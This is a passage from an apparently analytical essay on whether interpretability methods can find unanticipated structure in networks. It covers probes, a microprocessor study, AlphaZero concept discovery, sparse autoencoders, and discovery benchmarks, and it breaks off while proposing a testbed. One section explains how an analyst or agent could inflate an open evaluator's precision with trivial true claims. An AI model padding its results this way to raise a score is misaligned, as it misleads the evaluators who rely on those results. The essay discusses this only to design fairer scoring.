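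A system could therefore compute with a variable at every step while a search of its internal values found no sign of it. Trained networks are unlikely to work this way, since such encryption is too slow for many practical uses. The example shows only that failing to find a variable does not prove that it is absent.

Interventions only partly solve this problem. They can confirm that a direction matters, but the analyst has to choose which direction to change, usually from the results of the same biased search. Lampinen and colleagues recommend describing the network's behaviour as completely as possible, then checking which parts of it the known features account for. In their experiment, an analyst who kept only the easy property's direction would see the network's accuracy on its other output fall to chance. This check can show that a feature is missing, but not which one, and it works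 only if the analyst tests the behaviour that depends on that feature. That is simple for a network with two outputs, but nobody can list all the behaviours to test in a language model.

### A microprocessor with known wiring

Neuroscientists face both kinds of error and usually can't check their findings against a known answer. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) applied standard neuroscience methods to a chip that engineers understand at every level, the MOS 6502 in the Apple I and the Commodore 64. They used a simulation of all 3,510 transistors and treated three video games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, as the chip's "behaviours".

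Jonas and Kording first removed transistors one at a time and checked whether each game would still start. Removing any one of 1,565 transistors had no effect, and removing any one of 1,560 stopped all three games. Some of the others were necessary for only one game, so an analyst might call one of them a "Donkey Kong transistor". Jonas and Kording call this grossly misleading, because the transistors carry out simple operations such as addition, which the games happen to use differently. The removals correctly showed which transistors each game needed, but the label misdescribed their function, and a test on more games would probably have exposed the error.

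Other methods also produced errors. A few transistors switched on at rates that closely tracked the brightness of the latest pixel on the screen, but none of the five that Jonas and Kording show was directly involved in setting it. An analysis of how parts of the chip influence each other correctly found that the registers affect the accumulator (a store for intermediate results), but for Pitfall it missed the accumulator's effect on the registers.

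They also reduced the activity of all the transistors to six components, much as an analyst might do with a network's activations. Without labels or a description of the design, this recovered two phases of the chip's clock and the signal that switches between reading and writing memory. Engineers could confirm that these were real parts of the design, but they explained little about how the chip processes information. The simulation covered only the startup of a game, so the components reflected only that period.

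Jonas and Kording did not find the chip's organisation into registers, adders and logic gates with any of these methods. They remark that the right structure would be fairly easy to test if somebody had a way of proposing it.

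## Whether microscope AI needs unanticipated discovery

The difficulty that Jonas and Kording describe also affects microscope AI, the proposal to learn from a trained model by inspecting it instead of using it to act. A probe can test for a structure that somebody has proposed, but people would want a microscope to show them things they had not thought of. This suggests an argument with three premises:

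1. Microscope AI is valuable because it could give people knowledge they lack.
2. Training a probe requires labels for the variable it will read.
3. Nobody can label what they cannot specify.

If all three are true, success in finding named variables, such as the board in Othello-GPT, is weak evidence that microscope AI would work.

### Knowledge that people lack

Some uses of microscope AI don't require new knowledge. Olah's microscope version of Google Translate would help someone learning Hungarian even if grammar books already contained every rule in it. But Sharkey and colleagues present microscope AI as a way to make scientific discoveries, and for that purpose the first premise is true, because a discovery has to be new.

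People can understand every concept in a claim without knowing that the claim is true. Peng and colleagues distinguish known concepts as inputs from unknown concepts as outputs, and suggest using sparse autoencoders to find concepts that predict health outcomes. Doctors would probably already have names for most of those concepts but not know how they relate to outcomes, for example that a certain complaint in a patient's notes predicts a return to hospital.

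If new relations are enough, probes could help find many of them. An analyst could list 1,000 familiar concepts, train a probe for each, and test all 499,500 pairs and roughly 166 million triples against an outcome. To keep the risk of any false match among the triples at 5%, the Bonferroni correction requires a p-value below 3 × 10⁻¹⁰, which means a result 6.3 standard errors from zero instead of the usual 1.96. An analyst who wants an 80% chance of detecting a particular relation would then need only about 6.5 times as much data as for a single test.

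The list of concepts is a more serious limit than the data. Before anyone reverse engineered a network that adds modulo 113, an analyst might have listed the two inputs, their sum, and whether the sum is 113 or more. Testing combinations of these would not have suggested a rotation. Scientific microscope AI therefore always needs new knowledge but only sometimes new concepts. When the concepts are familiar, probes are more useful than the argument implies.

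### Asking the model for its findings

A capable language model can also report its findings in text, which may make inspecting it unnecessary. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts written by an unreleased model. According to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*, OpenAI had posed roughly 4,000 problems to the model. Most of the results came from one fixed procedure, which took an average of about three hours of ChatGPT Pro's thinking. The claims include a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a well-known problem in theoretical computer science. If even a small share of the results are correct and new, running this model has produced far more new mathematics than anyone has obtained by inspecting a model.

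People then have to trust the output or check it. OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the next day because of a sign error and revised 14 others, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers*. Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026) reports that about 42% of the main results have a version in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step of a proof. OpenAI consulted an independent group of mathematicians about the release, but the group has not endorsed the results, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*.

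OpenAI says its model produced nearly every paper from a single prompt to a single agent, but it has not published the prompts. In Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*, the mathematician Andrew Sutherland advises treating such claims as unverified until OpenAI releases the model and others can replicate the results.

Checking a proof does not show that the result is new. In 2025 an OpenAI manager announced that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. But according to The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened*, the model had found existing papers that the person who maintains the list of problems had missed.

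Mathematics is still unusually well suited to this approach, because a mathematician can check a proof without trusting the model that wrote it. Checking a model's claim about the cause of a disease would require new data or an experiment. A correct proof also remains valid even if the model failed on thousands of other problems, whereas a correlation becomes weaker evidence the more correlations the analyst has tested.

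Many models cannot put what they have learned into words. A chess program produces moves and evaluations, and many image models produce only vectors, so people have to learn from the models' behaviour or internals. Even when a model writes a proof, people may learn little from it that they can use elsewhere. Mint reports that mathematicians have questioned whether AI-generated solutions are clear enough to build on, although OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* describes further work inspired by an earlier AI-generated disproof.

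Asking a model for answers also gives up some of the safety that Hubinger hoped to gain by not building an agent, because OpenAI got its manuscripts by having a powerful model work on problems for hours. The manuscripts weaken the case for a microscope where people can check what a model writes. But people chose the 4,000 problems, so even if the answers were unanticipated, the manuscripts are not evidence about whether inspection can find something that nobody asked about.

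### Candidates proposed in bulk

The second premise is true of an ordinary probe, which needs labelled concepts. *Contrastive Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Planning of Chess-Playing Agents* (2024) gives this as a reason to use sparse autoencoders instead. But an analyst doesn't have to think of every concept personally. People or AI systems could propose a huge number of candidates, a language model could label examples of each, and probes could check which ones the network represents. *Discover-then-Name* does something similar in reverse, starting with the features and matching them to a vocabulary.

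Using a language model to suggest what to probe for would extend probing well beyond what one person could think of, and it might have found the "mine" and "theirs" encoding in Othello-GPT. A model asked for 100 ways to label a disc could well have included whether it belongs to the player about to move. A probe would then have confirmed the encoding in minutes.

Zhang's list of about 700 properties left many features of an Othello network unexplained, although some of those features may mean nothing. A language model could write a longer list for Othello, a simple game with well-known rules, but a list of candidates for a model of protein structure would be much harder to write.

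If an AI system proposes many candidate concepts and a probe confirms the right one, most of the discovery lies in the proposal. Success rates for probes on named variables don't measure how well anyone proposes concepts. This objection therefore describes a way microscope AI could work, but it doesn't make those success rates better evidence for microscope AI.

### Concepts from AlphaZero's choices

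A method can also use labels that do not name the concept. The best evidence comes from AlphaZero, which reached superhuman strength at chess by training only on games against itself. It combines a network, which suggests moves and evaluates positions, with a search through possible continuations. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (2022) used probes to look for concepts that chess players already had, and the probes could read many of them accurately from the network. *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2025) looked for concepts that players did not have.

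They began with positions from AlphaZero's own games in which two versions of the system, 75 points apart on the Elo scale of playing strength, disagreed about the best move. For each position they took the line of play that AlphaZero's search preferred and a worse line that it had considered. They recorded the network's activations after each move t, z⁺ₜ for the preferred line and z⁻ₜ for the worse one, and looked for a vector v that solves

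minimise ‖v‖₁ subject to v·z⁺ₜ ≥ v·z⁻ₜ for every move t

The constraints require v to score the preferred line at least as high as the worse line at every move. If the plan avoids something, such as losing a piece, the inequality is reversed. Minimising ‖v‖₁, the sum of the absolute values of v's entries, favours a vector with few nonzero entries. A vector of zeros would satisfy the constraints as written, so a solution is useful only if there is some minimum gap between the two lines' scores. The problem is convex, so a solver cannot get stuck at a solution that is only locally best.

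Suppose the activations have three numbers, and subtracting the other line's activations from the preferred line's gives (2, 1, −1) after one move and (2, −1, 1) after the next. The first number is higher in the preferred line both times, while each of the other two is higher once and lower once. The vector (1, 0, 0) gives a gap of 2 both times, and no vector with a smaller sum of absolute values gives a gap that large both times. Schut and colleagues also added constraints from worse lines that branch off later in the plan, to narrow the choice.

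A single vector found this way may mean nothing. One of the two layers Schut and colleagues used has 16,384 numbers. If a plan supplied ten independent comparisons and each number was equally likely to be higher in either line, about 16 would be higher in the preferred line in all ten by chance. The researchers therefore relied heavily on filters.

### Filters for teachability and novelty

One filter tested whether a concept could be taught. For each vector, Schut and colleagues collected other positions in which it also scored AlphaZero's preferred line higher, and called these the concept's prototypes. The student was an earlier version of AlphaZero, the latest one that chose the same move as the teacher in fewer than 20% of the prototypes. This requirement removed 97.6% of the candidates. They then trained the student on some of a concept's prototypes and tested it on others. In the examples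 they show, students trained on prototypes improved more than students trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games.

The other filter tested whether a concept was specific to AlphaZero's play. Schut and colleagues ran grandmasters' games and AlphaZero's games through the network and extracted a set of main directions from each. They then measured how well each set could rebuild the concept vector:

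novelty = error using directions from human games − error using directions from AlphaZero's games

They kept a concept only if this was positive for every number of directions they tried, which removed another 27.1%. Fewer than 18 of every 1,000 original candidates would pass both filters.

This score is only indirect evidence that a concept is new to people. Grandmasters may understand an idea but rarely play it because they think it is bad or because their opponents avoid it. The two sets of games also overlapped heavily. At one layer, AlphaZero's games covered 8,269 independent directions and the human games 7,857.

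### The grandmasters' scores

Schut and colleagues then tested the surviving concepts on four grandmasters, all current or former world champions. Each grandmaster solved puzzles for three or four concepts, studied AlphaZero's continuations for the same puzzles, and then solved new puzzles for those concepts. They never saw a name or description of any concept. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

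| Grandmaster | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| All four | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

All four improved, but the sample is very small. Scores rose on 8 of the 13 concepts, stayed level on 3 and fell on 2. If each of the ten changes had been equally likely to be a rise or a fall, the chance of at least eight rises would still have been 5.5%.

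Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept with a standard error of 0.12, which would put the gain about seven standard errors above zero. That standard error appears too small. Scores rose for 8 concepts, stayed the same for 3 and fell for 2, for a net gain of 11 puzzles, and this spread implies a standard error of at least 0.32. The average gain would then be at most 2.7 standard errors above zero, which is suggestive but much less decisive.

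The greater weakness is that Schut and colleagues report no comparison group of grandmasters who studied equally difficult AlphaZero positions unrelated to the concepts. They acknowledge that the lessons may simply have prompted the players to look for more complicated and counterintuitive moves, although they think such experienced players are less susceptible to this effect.

The student networks' results make this explanation more plausible. Students trained on a concept's prototypes did better than students trained on random positions, even when tested on random positions. The prototypes therefore seem to be good chess lessons in general, so a grandmaster could have benefited from them without learning the particular concept.

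### What was new in the AlphaZero concepts

Before searching, Schut and colleagues chose chess, assumed that a concept is a direction using few of a layer's numbers, and required it to explain why AlphaZero preferred one line to another. They did not specify what any concept would be about. Their search is therefore at the same level as the work on modular addition, where an analyst has only an outcome to explain. Unlike in modular addition, they had no formula or answer key to confirm what they found.

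One of their examples shows how hard it is to say what a concept contains. In one puzzle, the grandmaster developed a bishop to the natural square, e3. AlphaZero first played it to g5, provoking a pawn move that weakens Black's king, and then retreated it to e3. The weakness makes a later queen sacrifice work. In another puzzle for the same concept, a quiet queen move prepares an unusual pawn sacrifice in front of White's own king. The grandmaster who studied this concept solved 0 of 4 puzzles before studying it and 2 of 4 after.

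Players already know about provoking weaknesses and sacrificing pieces, but Schut and colleagues say that the combination was new in these positions. They concede that it may not be clear what the puzzles have in common. They also linked the vector to the human-labelled concepts of gaining space and recapturing pieces. This looks more like a new relation among familiar ideas than a concept people have no words for, but it is hard to be sure because describing any concept in words makes it sound familiar.

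The study nevertheless shows that the third premise is too strong. AlphaZero's search labelled each line as preferred or worse, and these labels picked out positions that had something in common that nobody had specified. A LessWrong post, *unsupervised methods for concept discovery in alphazero*, connects the study with Collin Burns's argument that unsupervised methods for finding concepts should scale to superhuman systems. A narrower version of the premise still holds, because nobody can deliberately label a variable that nobody suspects. An analyst who uses a system's choices as labels still has to work out what concept the labels identify, or teach it by example as Schut and colleagues did. The approach also needs better and worse choices to compare, which a game-playing system produces constantly but a model that only describes images does not.

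### Rediscovering categories the method never saw

Named variables can still help researchers calibrate a tool. Before searching for new concepts, Schut and colleagues used human-labelled ones to check that their optimisation worked. If the check had failed, they would have had good reason not to start the search.

Passing a test on known structure is usually less informative than failing it. Suppose methods that can find unknown structure pass 90% of the time, and methods that can't pass 60% of the time. An analyst who initially thinks a method is equally likely to be either kind should be 60% confident that it can find unknown structure if it passes, but only 20% confident if it fails. The value of a pass also depends on whether the analyst could use the same method without the answers, which is impossible with a labelled probe.

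In *Towards Open-Ended Visual Scientific Discovery with Sparse Autoencoders*, Beattie, Stevens and colleagues (2025) ran a test that meets this condition. They trained autoencoders with 16,384 features on the activations of DINOv3, an image model that learned without labels. The training images came from ImageNet, a general collection of photographs. They then used a different collection, ADE20K, with labels the autoencoders had never seen. In ADE20K, people have marked the parts of each picture that belong to 151 categories, such as "person" or "toilet".

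For each category, Beattie and colleagues found the feature that best predicted which patches of an image belonged to it. They counted the category as recovered if that feature's average precision was at least 0.3. Average precision is the area under a curve that plots precision against recall, and a perfect feature scores 1.

| Method | Categories recovered |
|---|---|
| Clustering (k-means) | 2.6% |
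| Principal components | 7.9% |
| Semi-nonnegative matrix factorisation | 7.9% |
| Plain sparse autoencoder | 26.4% |
| With nested (Matryoshka) dictionaries | 40.5% |
| With nested dictionaries and TopK | 57.6% |

These differences make the test useful for comparing methods. An analyst with only principal components would have missed most of the categories the best autoencoder found. The choice of image model mattered just as much. When Beattie and colleagues replaced DINOv3 with Perception Encoder, the best type of autoencoder recovered only 9.2% of the categories, although its reconstruction error was lower.

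The numbers probably overstate how well the method would work in a real search. Beattie and colleagues used labels from ADE20K's training images to choose the best layer and autoencoder settings. They also used labels to pick the best feature for each category. Someone looking for unknown structure would have no such labels and would have to recognise the right feature among 16,384. The threshold of 0.3 is also lenient, since a feature can pass it while responding to many patches outside the category.

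They next applied the method to scientific images of fish. After training on 56,300 pictures, an autoencoder recovered 7 of 10 body parts that experts had marked in a separate set. Parts that covered more of the images were easier to recover, just as common features are more likely to recur across random seeds.

The last experiment came closest to a real search. Some subspecies of two *Heliconius* butterflies, *H. erato* and *H. melpomene*, have evolved to look almost identical. Beattie and colleagues trained autoencoders on 24,800 *Heliconius* images and ranked the features by how well they separated three of these look-alike pairs:

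selectivity = 2 × |AUROC − 0.5|

A score of 1 means the feature separates the two subspecies perfectly, and 0 means it does no better than chance. This ranking uses the name of each subspecies but no information about which traits distinguish them. In all three pairs, the top-ranked feature corresponded to a trait that biologists already use, such as the fringe of the hindwing. For each pair, between 60% and 100% of the top five features corresponded to known traits. One of the paper's authors, a specialist in butterfly wings, made these judgements, so an independent check would strengthen the result.

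Ranking makes the search practical because an expert has to examine five features instead of thousands. A few highly ranked features matched no known trait. These could be new traits, differences in how people photographed the specimens, or accidents of training. Beattie and colleagues did not try to establish which, and they claim no new biological discovery. They did unexpectedly find that the *H. melpomene* image that ranked highest on one feature was a mislabelled *H. erato*.

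The original conclusion therefore holds for labelled probes, whose success shows mainly that a network contains what somebody already suspected, but it is too pessimistic about methods that can run without a named target. The image study is moderate evidence that such methods can find common visual categories and well-known traits, and weaker evidence that they can find rare or unfamiliar ones. The AlphaZero study provides more direct evidence because nobody knew the concepts in advance, but it included only four players and about 100 puzzle attempts. A larger version of the AlphaZero study with a comparison group would do more to settle whether microscope AI can work than another probe for an already named variable.

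## How a testbed could reward findings it did not ask for

In the butterfly experiment, a few highly ranked features matched no known trait, and a list of known traits could not show whether those features were real. A testbed can avoid this problem if its designer controls the process that generated the data, because the designer can then check unexpected claims. OpenHypBench, the benchmark in *Searching for What Matters*, takes this approach with tables of data, and a similar design could work for networks.

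### How OpenHypBench generates its tables

The designers start with a public dataset, such as a lender's loan records. They keep the names and types of the variables and the range of values each one takes, but replace the relationships between them. Claude Opus 4.8 proposes new mechanisms for each table from the list of variables and the outcome, without seeing any generated data. The 351 mechanisms that the designers kept fall into seven families:

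| Family | How the mechanism works | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Interaction reversal | The direction of the effect depends on another variable | 71 |
| Subpopulation | The effect exists only in one group | 57 |
| Derived feature | The cause combines several variables, for example as a ratio | 50 |
| Mediation | The cause acts through another variable | 49 |
| Non-monotone | The effect is strongest at both ends of a range, or in the middle | 47 |
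| Simpson's reversal | The overall trend is the opposite of the trend within each group | 47 |
| Threshold | The effect begins above a certain value | 30 |

The designers combine the mechanisms for each table into one causal model, in which a formula computes each variable from its direct causes and random noise. They run the model between one and ten million times to produce the rows of the table.

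Some variables are decoys, which correlate with an outcome but don't affect it. Suppose a customer's age affects both how often they buy and which newsletter they read, but only buying frequency affects whether they leave. The newsletter will correlate with leaving, but switching a customer to another newsletter would not change whether they leave. An analyst who relies on correlations will report the newsletter as a cause.

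Each table has about 23 planted mechanisms on average. For every claim, the analyst must state the variables involved, the form, direction and size of the effect, and any group it is limited to.

### Testing a claim by intervention

To test a claim, the evaluator sets the relevant variable T to one value in the hidden model, recomputes everything that depends on it, and then repeats this with another value. It measures

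τ = E[Y | do(T = t₁), c] − E[Y | do(T = t₀), c]

where Y is the outcome, c is the group to which the claim applies, and do(T = t) means that the evaluator sets T rather than selecting rows in which T already has that value. The evaluator uses 60,000 pairs of simulated rows for each claim.

The claimed size can differ from the measured effect by at most 10%. If an analyst claims that a gap of more than 47 days between purchases raises the risk of losing a customer by six percentage points, the measured effect has to be between about 5.5 and 6.7 points. The newsletter claim would fail because τ would be close to zero, even though the correlation in the table is real.

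The evaluator then removes duplicate claims and calculates precision from the rest. For recall, Claude Opus 4.8 decides which supported claims are equivalent to planted mechanisms. A supported claim that is not equivalent to any planted mechanism still counts towards precision.

| Method | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| HypAgent | 0.47 | 0.51 | 0.49 |
| Claude Code | 0.31 | 0.39 | 0.35 |
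| AutoDiscovery | 0.21 | 0.38 | 0.27 |
| Language model that cannot run code | 0.18 | 0.33 | 0.24 |
| Ranking variables by correlation | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.00 |

HypAgent missed 172 of the 351 mechanisms. It got the form of the effect wrong in 87 cases and the size wrong in 32, and it never identified the variable in the other 53. It had therefore found a relevant variable in 69% of its failures. The stronger methods recovered between 58% and 84% of the derived features, but all the methods had trouble with thresholds, effects limited to one group, and Simpson's reversals.

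In a separate set of tests, doubling the number of variables from 50 to 100 lowered HypAgent's F1 from 0.61 to 0.45. Increasing the number of rows from ten thousand to ten million raised it from 0.44 to 0.61.

### Scoring true claims outside the list

Suppose a designer plants five structures in a network and an analyst makes ten claims about it. Three claims match planted structures, two are true but missing from the answer key, and five are false. Scoring against a closed answer key credits only the three matches. An open evaluator tests all ten claims, so it can also credit the two true ones that the key omits.

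| Measure | Closed key | Open evaluator |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | 3/10 = 0.30 | 5/10 = 0.50 |
| Recall | 3/5 = 0.60 | 3/5 = 0.60 |
| F1 | 0.40 | 0.55 |

If the analyst had left out the two unlisted claims, the F1 would have been 0.46 under both methods. Reporting these two true findings therefore lowers the analyst's score under the closed key and raises it under the open evaluator.

The reward is limited, however, because recall still depends on the list. An analyst who found none of the plants but made five true, important, unlisted claims would have a precision of 1 and a recall and F1 of 0. An open evaluator should therefore report the number of supported unlisted claims separately.

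HypAgent probably made very few such claims. It averaged 26.3 attempts to develop a hypothesis per table, or about 395 in total, so it submitted at most that many claims. If 47% of them were supported, that makes at most about 187 supported claims, and it needed 179 to match the mechanisms it recovered. That leaves fewer than ten supported claims outside the list, assuming that the 47% pools all the tables and that each recovered mechanism needed its own claim.

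The designers chose everything that affects the outcome, so a true claim about one of these tables that is not on their list is usually a consequence of what they planted. For example, some background variables affect the outcome only by changing a planted cause. A claim about such a variable can be true without being listed, but it adds nothing beyond what the list already implies.

### Trivial truths

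An open evaluator also makes it easier to raise the score with claims of little value. OpenHypBench doesn't count a claim as new if it differs from an earlier one only in wording, direction or size, but it does if the claim applies to a different group. If the effect is the same in every group, an analyst who has found the 47-day threshold could therefore make separate, true claims that it holds for customers in Germany, customers in France, customers over 40, and so on.

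Adding 20 of them to the earlier example would raise precision from 5/10 to 25/30 and F1 from 0.55 to 0.70, although the analyst would have learned nothing more. With recall at 0.60, F1 cannot exceed 0.75 however many true claims the analyst adds, but a precision score reported alone can approach 1.

One solution is to give credit only if a claim improves predictions on fresh data. Let S be the claims already credited and L(S) the error of a simple model that predicts the outcome from them. The gain from a further claim h is

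gain = L(S) − L(S and h)

Suppose the outcome is 2A + B, where A and B are independent and each is +1 or −1. With no claims, the best prediction is 0 and the mean squared error is 5. A claim about A lowers the error to 1, so it gains 4. A claim about B then removes the remaining error and gains 1. Once the model includes A, 20 more claims about A in particular groups gain nothing.

HypAgent applies a similar rule to its own search. After accepting a hypothesis, it fits a linear model to the variables it has already named, subtracts the model's predictions from the outcome, and searches the remainder. Without this step, the number of duplicates rose by 68.8%, precision fell by 0.15 and recall by 0.12.

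Predictive gain can't replace the intervention test, because the newsletter would help predict which customers leave if nobody had reported buying frequency yet. A claim should pass that test before it gets credit for its gain. When two true claims overlap, the one submitted first gets most of the credit. The total gain from a list of claims doesn't depend on their order, so it is a fairer score for the list than the separate gains.

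Rewarding claims in proportion to their gain would also favour prominent structure. Suppose half of all customers leave, and the 47-day threshold divides customers into two equal groups. An effect of six percentage points then explains only 0.36% of the variance in the outcome. HypAgent drops any candidate that explains less than 2% of the remaining variance in a quick check, so it could easily miss this one. But on 10,000 fresh rows the effect would be about six standard errors from zero. To protect small effects, an evaluator could give the same credit to every claim whose gain is clearly above zero, though the designer would still have to decide which effects are too small to matter.

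### Ecological patterns in wildlife photographs

Real data contain many more unlisted truths, but these are harder to check. Zhao, Beery and Mac Aodha (2026), in *Autonomous Scientific Discovery via Iterative Meta-Reflection*, used records from iNaturalist, a website where people upload photographs of wildlife with a date and location. They collected patterns from published ecology, such as monarch butterflies moving north in spring, and kept those they could also detect in the records. Their smaller dataset has 800 observations and nine patterns, and the larger has 50,000 observations and twelve patterns.

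Their AI agent, DiscoPER, receives the data but no question to answer. It writes code to test its own hypotheses, and accepts one only if the effect is large enough and statistically significant both in the data it has explored and in held-out data. It recovered eight of the nine patterns and eight of the twelve, counting partial matches. On the two datasets, 72.7% and 74.2% of its hypotheses passed the test.

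DiscoPER could propose one hypothesis in each of 100 rounds, so about 73 passed on the smaller dataset, which had only nine listed patterns. Some of these were probably versions of the same pattern, but many must have described patterns outside the list. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that easy or obvious hypotheses can raise the pass rate, which is one reason they also report recall. With Claude Opus 4.6 as its language model, DiscoPER had a slightly higher pass rate, 76.5%, but recovered only four of the nine patterns. When a user told it which facts were already known, such as that fungi peak in autumn, the pass rate fell from 72.7% to 45.5%, as we would expect if familiar facts had accounted for many of the earlier successes.

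A hypothesis that passes may also be false of nature. If people photograph mushrooms mostly on autumn walks, both the records and the data held back for checking will overstate the autumn peak. In OpenHypBench, the evaluator could set the month and rerun the world, but that is impossible with a collection of photographs.

To check whether an agent relies on memory, Zhao and colleagues reversed five well-known relationships in another version of the smaller dataset, for example by moving 70% of the fungus observations to spring. DiscoPER continued to propose some familiar patterns, but its tests rejected those that the altered data contradicted. A designer of a network testbed could likewise plant structures that are the opposite of what an experienced analyst would guess.

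### Planted attributes in cover letters

*Interpretable Feature Discovery from Unstructured Data Using LLMs and Statistical Choice Models* (Arnaudo, Bennouna and Martin, 2026) planted attributes in text instead. A language model wrote 200 cover letters for a software security job, varying 18 attributes such as years of experience, knowledge of Python and open-source work. Sixteen were targets and two were controls. One control, the letter's fluency, was unrelated to the job.

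In the pairwise method, a language model compares pairs of letters and describes how they differ. It then groups the descriptions into features, and a statistical model uses the comparisons to score each letter on each feature. A feature tracks an attribute if the two correlate strongly enough across the letters. The pairwise method found features for all 16 target attributes, while a direct approach, in which a language model read the whole collection at once, found features for 13. Each approach reported 21 features. Of these, 16 from the pairwise method and 13 from the direct approach tracked exactly one attribute.

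This scoring cannot credit a correct feature that isn't on the list of planted attributes. The language model that wrote the letters may well have varied their warmth or confidence without being told to. A feature that measured warmth accurately would match no planted attribute, so it would lower the share of features that Arnaudo and colleagues count as attributable. They also treat it as an improvement when their reliability filter removes features that match no planted attribute. That is reasonable if the removed features are noise, but the test doesn't show whether they are.

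For real debates on a Reddit forum, which have no answer key, they instead tested whether the discovered features could predict which of two replies had changed someone's mind. Twenty-nine features predicted correctly for 62.6% of new pairs, where chance is 50%, but the length of the reply alone did so for 59.3%. The small gap suggests that the features may not add much to what length already predicts.

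### Scoring the evidence instead of the answer

*TruthInsightBench* (2026) gives the list of expected findings an even smaller role. Its 40 tasks use data from published studies, and the agent receives a neutral research goal without the study's conclusions. A language model judges the evidence for each of the agent's claims on 29 points, such as whether the agent tested a competing explanation. The score for a task is

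score = 0.60S₁ + 0.20S₂ + bonuses − penalty

where S₁ and S₂ are the quality scores, out of 100, of the agent's two best distinct claims. Matching the study's own findings adds at most 10 points, and reporting several good claims adds at most another 10. Each claim that the agent's own results clearly contradict costs 5 points, up to a limit of 10. An agent therefore gains little from a long list of weak claims.

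Four coding agents built on the same language model scored between 58.4 and 60.3. They earned 83% to 87% of the points for novelty but only 11% to 16% of those for testing controls and alternative explanations. By this measure, the agents found it much easier to make claims that looked new than to show that they were true. But the comparison depends on a single language model's judgement, and there is no hidden causal model to check that judgement against.

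### A proposed version for networks

The following benchmark is only a proposal. It reuses the most useful part of OpenHypBench, an evaluator that can test previously unseen claims.

A network is already a causal model that its owner can run. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026) writes a small one as

H₁ = f₁(X), H₂ = f₂(H₁), Y = f₃(H₂)

where X is the input, H₁ and H₂ are activations and Y is the output. Setting a neuron to zero, or replacing an activation with one from another input, is an intervention in the same sense as setting a variable in a table.

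The difficulty is that the columns of a table have names and a network's activations do not. A simulated world such as Othello helps here. If an analyst claims that a network tracks some property of the board, a short program can compute that property for any number of new games. The designer doesn't have to think of the property first. The evaluator could test each claim in three steps:

1. The analyst submits a program that computes the property, the layer and direction where the network supposedly stores it, and a prediction of how the network's moves will change if that direction changes.
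2. The evaluator plays new games and measures how well the direction tracks the property. It compares the result with those from untrained networks, and checks whether the property explains anything that previously credited claims do not.
3. The evaluator edits the direction in positions the analyst has not seen and compares the network's moves with the prediction.

Huben's possible feature for a line of five discs shows how the second step would work. Suppose the reading along some direction is 1 when all five discs are "mine" and 0 otherwise, and each tile is "mine" half the time, independently of the others. The best weighted sum of the five tile states explains only 5/31, or about 16%, of the variation in the reading. The line explains all of it, so it earns credit even if the analyst has already reported the five tiles. If the reading were instead the number of "mine" discs among the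 five, the tiles would explain all of the variation and the line would add nothing.

The third step tests whether the network uses the line. If changing the reading without changing the five tile directions has no effect on the moves, the claim about use is wrong, though the claim about storage may still be correct. The evaluator should report the two results separately.

*Can Neural Networks Learn by Experimenting on Themselves?* (2026) uses a related test of prediction. In one experiment, where the functional organisation is known, a learner sees the results of 88 interventions on each network: 24 disable a single component, 56 disable a pair, and eight substitute one component for another. The learner must then predict the effects of interventions it has not seen. The researchers fixed their four main hypotheses before running 20 new random seeds. Predicting new interventions is a good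 test for unlisted findings because the score does not depend on how the designer would have described the structure.

It is also safer than using published explanations of real networks as an answer key. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) compared an AI agent's descriptions of network components with those in earlier papers. Earlier work had described one attention head in the small language model Pythia-160M as attending to the previous token. When they tested the head on 150 passages, it attended most to the previous token only 42% of the time. An agent that reasonably disagreed with the published description would have lost credit. They also found signs that their agent's language model had memorised at least one of the published analyses. Analysts could likewise learn a network testbed's planted structures from published results,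 so each major evaluation would need new ones.

### What the designer would plant

The testbed should contain several planted structures that differ in prominence. If all of them are easy to see, a method that finds only the strongest patterns will score as well as one that searches thoroughly. The table shows how this might work for networks trained on a modified version of Othello.

| Element | Example | What it tests |
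|---|---|---|
| Prominent plant | Edge tiles are closed for the first ten moves | Whether the method works at all |
| Rare plant | A corner is closed to a player with a line of five discs | Whether the analyst looks beyond the strongest patterns |
| Decoy | Which player has more discs | Whether the analyst mistakes a correlation for something the network uses |
| Blank model | A network trained on ordinary Othello | How often the analyst reports a change that is not there |

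The designer should also plant different kinds of structure. Changing a rule of the game plants a variable that affects which moves are legal, but it doesn't determine how the network will encode or compute that variable. To plant an algorithm, the designer could compile a program into the weights or choose an architecture that favours a particular method. For example, constant attention favours the Pizza algorithm in modular addition.

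It is harder to be sure that a trained network ignores a decoy than it is in OpenHypBench. For example, players with more discs are more likely to have a line of five, but the rules never refer to the disc count. The network might still compute it as a by-product or use it as a shortcut. The designer would have to test every decoy by intervention, and should credit a claim that the network uses one if the evidence supports it.

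The analyst shouldn't know which models are blank, and the evaluator should test claims about blank models the same way as claims about the others. The evaluator would then reject a report of a closed corner in a blank model but accept a correct report about how the network represents ordinary Othello.

The designer should also record everything the analyst received, including instructions, examples and tool output. The record should include any filters, since AuditBench's sparse autoencoder tool discarded features about communication style before the investigator saw them. It should also include the analyst's failed hypotheses, which show how many patterns the analyst tried before finding one that worked. *Discovery Foundation Models* (Yang, Yin and Wu, 2026) similarly defines the product of an investigation by an AI system as the new knowledge together with a record of the alternatives,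 failures and revisions that led to it.

### Releasing hints in stages

A designer could measure how much help an analyst needs by starting with almost no information and adding hints. For the rare plant, the stages might be:

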